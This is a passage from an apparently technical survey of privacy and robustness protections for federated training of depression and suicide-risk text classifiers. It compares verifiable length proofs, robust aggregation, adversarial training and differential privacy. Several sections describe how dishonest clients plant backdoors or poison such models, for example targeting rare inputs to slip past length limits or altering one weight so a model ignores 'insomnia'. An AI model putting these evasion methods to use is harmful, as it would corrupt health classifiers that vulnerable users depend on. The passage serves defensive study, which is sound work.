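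*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has the clients check one another. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares for the other clients, who verify the proof together without learning the update. This works for any check that looks at one update at a time, including a check of its direction. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) returns to simple limits on an update's length and concentrates on speed. The table shows the work one client does per round. The researchers used different machines, so only large differences mean much.

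| System | Numbers in the update | Computing time | Data transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 262,000 | 157 s on a fast machine, 514 s on a slow one | 75 MB |
| EIFFeL, 100 clients | 10,000 | 11 s | 132 MB |
| Armadillo | 16,000 | 15 s | 0.66 MB |

The LoRA adapter described earlier for BERT has about 295,000 numbers. With RoFL, a client would need three to ten minutes per round and send about 84 MB instead of 1.2 MB. The server would need about 22 seconds per client, or about three hours for 500 clients unless several machines share the work. Ten clinics could handle this load, but volunteers' phones probably couldn't. With EIFFeL, each of 100 clients would transfer almost 4 GB, and the load also grows with the square of the number of clients.

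A small classifier on a frozen BERT has only 769 weights, so proofs for its updates take little computing. Armadillo needs about one second of computing for 1,000 numbers on a recent laptop chip. It needs three exchanges of messages per round, whereas the closest earlier system needs 9 to 13. In a simulation with 1,000 clients, a round took 37–55 seconds instead of at least 203–341. If a client breaks the protocol, Armadillo finishes the round without it. In RoFL, a client that sends inconsistent masks can force the server to abandon the round and start again with other clients.

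Lycklama and colleagues found a faster way to enforce a different limit, which applies to each number in an update rather than to the length of the whole update. After the clients have committed to their updates, the server picks some of the numbers at random and asks for proofs only for those. This reduced the computing time from 154 to 9 seconds. If at least 0.5% of the numbers break the limit, checking about 3,700 numbers misses the violation only once in 100 million times. However, an attacker who changes a single number would usually go undetected. Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be very sophisticated, which is plausible for a neural network. But in a classifier with one weight per word, changing a single weight is enough to make the model ignore "insomnia". Such models are small, so the server can check every number.

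### What a length proof can't catch

A length proof says nothing about whether an update is honest, so updates based on false labels pass it.

Backdoors can also get through if they target rare inputs. Lycklama and colleagues simulated training on handwritten digits with 3,383 clients. Each round used 30 clients, one of them dishonest. They limited updates to 1.5 times the median length, which the server can calculate from clients' reported lengths. A backdoor that made the model read ordinary sevens as ones then worked less than 10% of the time. When the attacker targeted only sevens written in the European style, which were rare in the data, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. Few honest clients had such sevens, so their updates did little to correct the error. The researchers conclude that a length limit can't stop this kind of attack without also preventing the model from learning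 unusual cases. For a suicide-risk classifier, these could include uncommon ways of saying goodbye.

The limit also applies to each update rather than each person, so someone with 20 enrolled phones gets 20 times as much influence. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests anonymous group signatures that reveal when one client submits several updates. These prevent a single phone from submitting twice, but they don't prevent a person from submitting through 20 phones enrolled under different names.

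Checking an update's direction would catch more, but the server needs something to compare it with. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues set the thresholds for all their checks using 10,000 clean public images. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), clients prove that their hidden models are close to a reference model, which the server trains on its own clean data. A depression project would have to collect trustworthy labelled posts for this, which federated learning was meant to avoid. With one user per phone, depressed users and controls also push the model in nearly opposite directions, so a direction check could reject one group.

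Rules that compare clients are even harder to run privately. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe an earlier system, BREA, that runs Multi-Krum on hidden updates but reveals the distance between every pair of them. With one user per phone, those distances would probably separate depressed users' phones from those of controls. Trusted hardware seems a more practical way to run such rules, because it can compare the updates and release only the result.

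### When honest users look like attackers

If 80 users push a weight by +1 and 20 push it by −1, the mean is 0.6 and the median is 1. The 20 users would have no effect on the median even if they pushed by −100. This stops attackers, but it also removes the influence of honest people whose posts differ from everyone else's. A trimmed mean that drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest values also gives 1.

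The problem is even worse for rare words. If only 5 of 100 users write "lithium", the other 95 send a change of zero for that word's embedding. The median is then zero in every round, so the model never learns anything about the word. The same happens to a language that appears at few clinics. If only one of five clinics has Korean posts, the other four send zeros for all the tokens that only Korean uses. Freezing the embeddings avoids this problem, but then the model has to rely on what it had already learned about lithium or Korean.

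A rare illness can disappear in the same way. Suppose 5 of 100 phones belong to depressed users, and the model currently gives everyone a 5% probability of depression, which is correct on average. If each phone sends one gradient step, the changes to the "depressed" bias are proportional to

depressed user: 1 − 0.05 = +0.95

control: 0 − 0.05 = −0.05

The mean change is zero, because the 5 changes of +0.95 from people with depression balance the 95 changes of −0.05 from everyone else, so the bias stays where it is. The median change is −0.05, so the bias keeps falling until the model classifies everyone as healthy. This happens without an attack, because the median suppresses the changes from people with depression as it would an attacker's. Clipping does less harm, but if the server limits each change to 0.5, the predicted probability of depression still settles at 2.6% instead of 5%.

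Few studies have measured this loss. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and a colleague, who found that robust rules can filter out honest clients with rare data, and that minority groups suffer most. *Fed-Credit* (2024) compares aggregation rules without any attack, on handwritten digits spread unevenly over the clients. Plain averaging, the median and the trimmed mean all reached about 96% accuracy. Multi-Krum reached 93.1%, Krum 85.3%, and FLTrust, another robust rule, 72.3%.

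The median's good result there is only partly reassuring, because overall accuracy can stay high even when accuracy for a small group falls sharply. If 5% of test users write in a minority language and accuracy for them falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only two points. Digits are also a poor stand-in for posts because they are all common, unlike most words.

Exclusion can also harm the client. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damage to reputation, lost payments and exclusion from later projects among the consequences for honest clients that a system wrongly flags. A clinic that serves refugees could plausibly be flagged because its patients write differently. In a group of ten clinics, someone can phone a flagged clinic and ask before excluding it.

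With thousands of phones, clipping is the safest starting point because it never discards anyone's update entirely. A project that needs more protection could average the updates in random groups first and then take the median of the group averages. With 100 phones in five groups of 20, a typical group would include one depressed user, and the bias in the example would stay roughly the same. The server could also use secure aggregation within each group. But one dishonest phone can corrupt its whole group's average, so this method is only sure to withstand two dishonest phones, compared with 49 for an ordinary median. It could also still lose words that only a few people write.

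Grouping phones by language would protect small languages better, if each group is large enough. Grouping them by diagnosis would protect depressed users, but the server would then need to know everyone's diagnosis. A project should report accuracy separately for each language and for rare conditions, whichever rule it chooses.

### Training on altered posts and membership inference

Adversarial training can make a model much more resistant to changes in its training posts than to changes in other posts, and an attacker can use this difference to work out who was in the training data.

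Suppose a model gives both a training post and a similar new post a probability of 0.90 for "depressed". After each post is misspelt in the way that lowers this probability most, the training post scores 0.85 and the new post 0.55. An attacker couldn't tell the posts apart from their original scores, but could infer from the second pair that the model was probably trained on the first post.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six methods of adversarial training on image classifiers, using the usual confidence-based membership inference attack and two new ones. All six made membership inference easier than ordinary training did. How much the models leaked depended on how well their resistance carried over to new images, how large a change they had to resist, and how much capacity they had.

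It is unclear whether this holds for text. The mechanism doesn't depend on images, but the evidence on altered training texts is mixed. Hughes and colleagues found that duplicating examples made membership inference easier, while adding paraphrases made it harder. But paraphrases are meant to vary the wording, whereas adversarial training uses the changes that mislead the model most. Khan and colleagues' adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on ordinary health tweets, which hints that the model memorised less, but they didn't test for leaks.

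A project that uses adversarial training should therefore run membership inference attacks on models trained with and without it, using both original and altered posts. This matters more in federated learning, because every client has the weights and can search offline for the most harmful changes to a post. If the main concern is typos and simple respellings, correcting the spelling before classification avoids the problem, since the model doesn't have to train on extra versions of anyone's post.

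### Noise as a defence against poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much any one person can change a model, and this includes anyone trying to sabotage it. If the server adds the noise and δ is small enough to ignore, k dishonest users are subject to the limit

probability of a backdoor with them ≤ e^(k × ε) × probability without them

With ε = 1, a backdoor that would appear by accident in 1% of training runs could appear in at most 2.7% of runs if one user is dishonest, and in at most 20% if three are. With five dishonest users, the limit is above 100%, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

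*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) measured how well the protection works in practice. One of its datasets has 1.6 million tweets, labelled positive or negative, from 660,120 accounts. Each account was a client, and about 100 clients took part in each round, one of them dishonest. The backdoor made the model label tweets containing "I feel great" as negative.

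| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary tweets | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 95% |
| Clipping only | 80% | 43% |
| Noise added by each client, ε = 1.9 | 58% | 20% |
| Clipping and noise added by the server, ε = 2.2 | 55% | 15% |

The noise reduced the backdoor's success, but the model was only 55% accurate, and guessing between the two labels would be right about half the time. The model had learned very little, so its resistance to the backdoor is weak evidence that noise can protect a useful model. Clipping alone more than halved the backdoor's success without lowering accuracy.

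Accuracy fell less for a model that predicts the next word in Reddit comments, trained on posts from 51,548 users. Three backdoors worked about 80% of the time without a defence, 60–70% with clipping, and 39–50% with noise added by the server at ε = 1.2. The noise lowered accuracy from about 19% to 16%. Naseri and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the large number of participants, but accuracy fell much more in the tweet experiment, which had far more participants, so their number can't be the whole explanation.

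Another weakness of having clients add the noise is that a dishonest client can leave it out. When attackers did this, their backdoors worked even better than with no defence, because the noise weakened only the honest clients' updates. The server can avoid this by adding the noise itself, but then it usually has to see the updates.

Clipping can't replace noise as a privacy protection. Naseri and colleagues also ran membership inference attacks on a model trained on Texas hospital discharge records split among four clients. When one client attacked the others, it correctly judged whether a record was in the training data 66% of the time without a defence and 65% with clipping (guessing would give 50%). Clipping combined with noise added by the server, at ε = 5.8, reduced this to 52% but lowered the model's accuracy from 56% to 45%.

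The main objection to using noise to defend a health classifier is that it weakens whatever only a few people contribute. Noise has the same effect on a trigger phrase from five fake accounts as on the word "lithium" from five patients. Enough noise to keep the model from learning the trigger will also keep it from learning about lithium.

At ε = 10 or less, four of Abdelkadir and colleagues' six private depression models labelled every test user as healthy, which is the outcome an attacker would want if they were trying to make the classifier miss depressed people. Naseri and colleagues tested only backdoors, so their results don't show whether noise helps against attacks that damage the model's overall performance. It makes more sense to choose the amount of noise for privacy alone, and to rely on clipping and enrolment checks against poisoning.

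### Combining the protections

Some protections need adjusting before they can work together. Under secure aggregation, for example, each phone has to add a share of the noise and prove that it has clipped its update.

The median is hard to combine with differential privacy too. Suppose 51 users push a weight by +1 and 50 push it by −1. If one user changes sides, the mean moves by about 0.02, but the median jumps from +1 to −1. The usual noise for an average would be far too small to hide that person. A system with all the protections is therefore more likely to use clipping with length proofs than the median or Krum, and the last row of the table is based on that assumption.

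| Combination | Protects against | Leaves open | Measured on health-related social media data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning alone | Collection of everyone's posts in one place | Labels and words in updates; membership inference; poisoning; evasion | Yes, mostly in simulations; *FedMental* lost about three points of macro F1 |
| With secure aggregation | A server that follows the protocol reading one client's update | What the sum and the finished model reveal; poisoning, which becomes harder to detect; evasion | Hardly; one depression study may have encrypted its gradients, but didn't measure the effect |
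| With differential privacy | Much of what the finished model reveals about one person, if ε is small; some poisoning by a few clients | The server reading updates, if it adds the noise itself; false data from many clients; evasion; loss of rare signs of illness | Yes; most of *FedMental*'s models learned nothing useful at ε = 10 or less |
| With robust aggregation | Extreme updates from a minority of clients | The server reading updates; membership inference; false labels; slow backdoors; evasion; loss of influence for unusual honest users | Not in any study described here; the closest test used tweets labelled for sentiment |
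| All together, with length proofs | The server reading one client's update; oversized updates; much of what the finished model reveals about one person, if ε is small | False labels; slow backdoors; evasion; loss of rare signs of illness; heavy computing unless the trained part is small | Not in any study described here |
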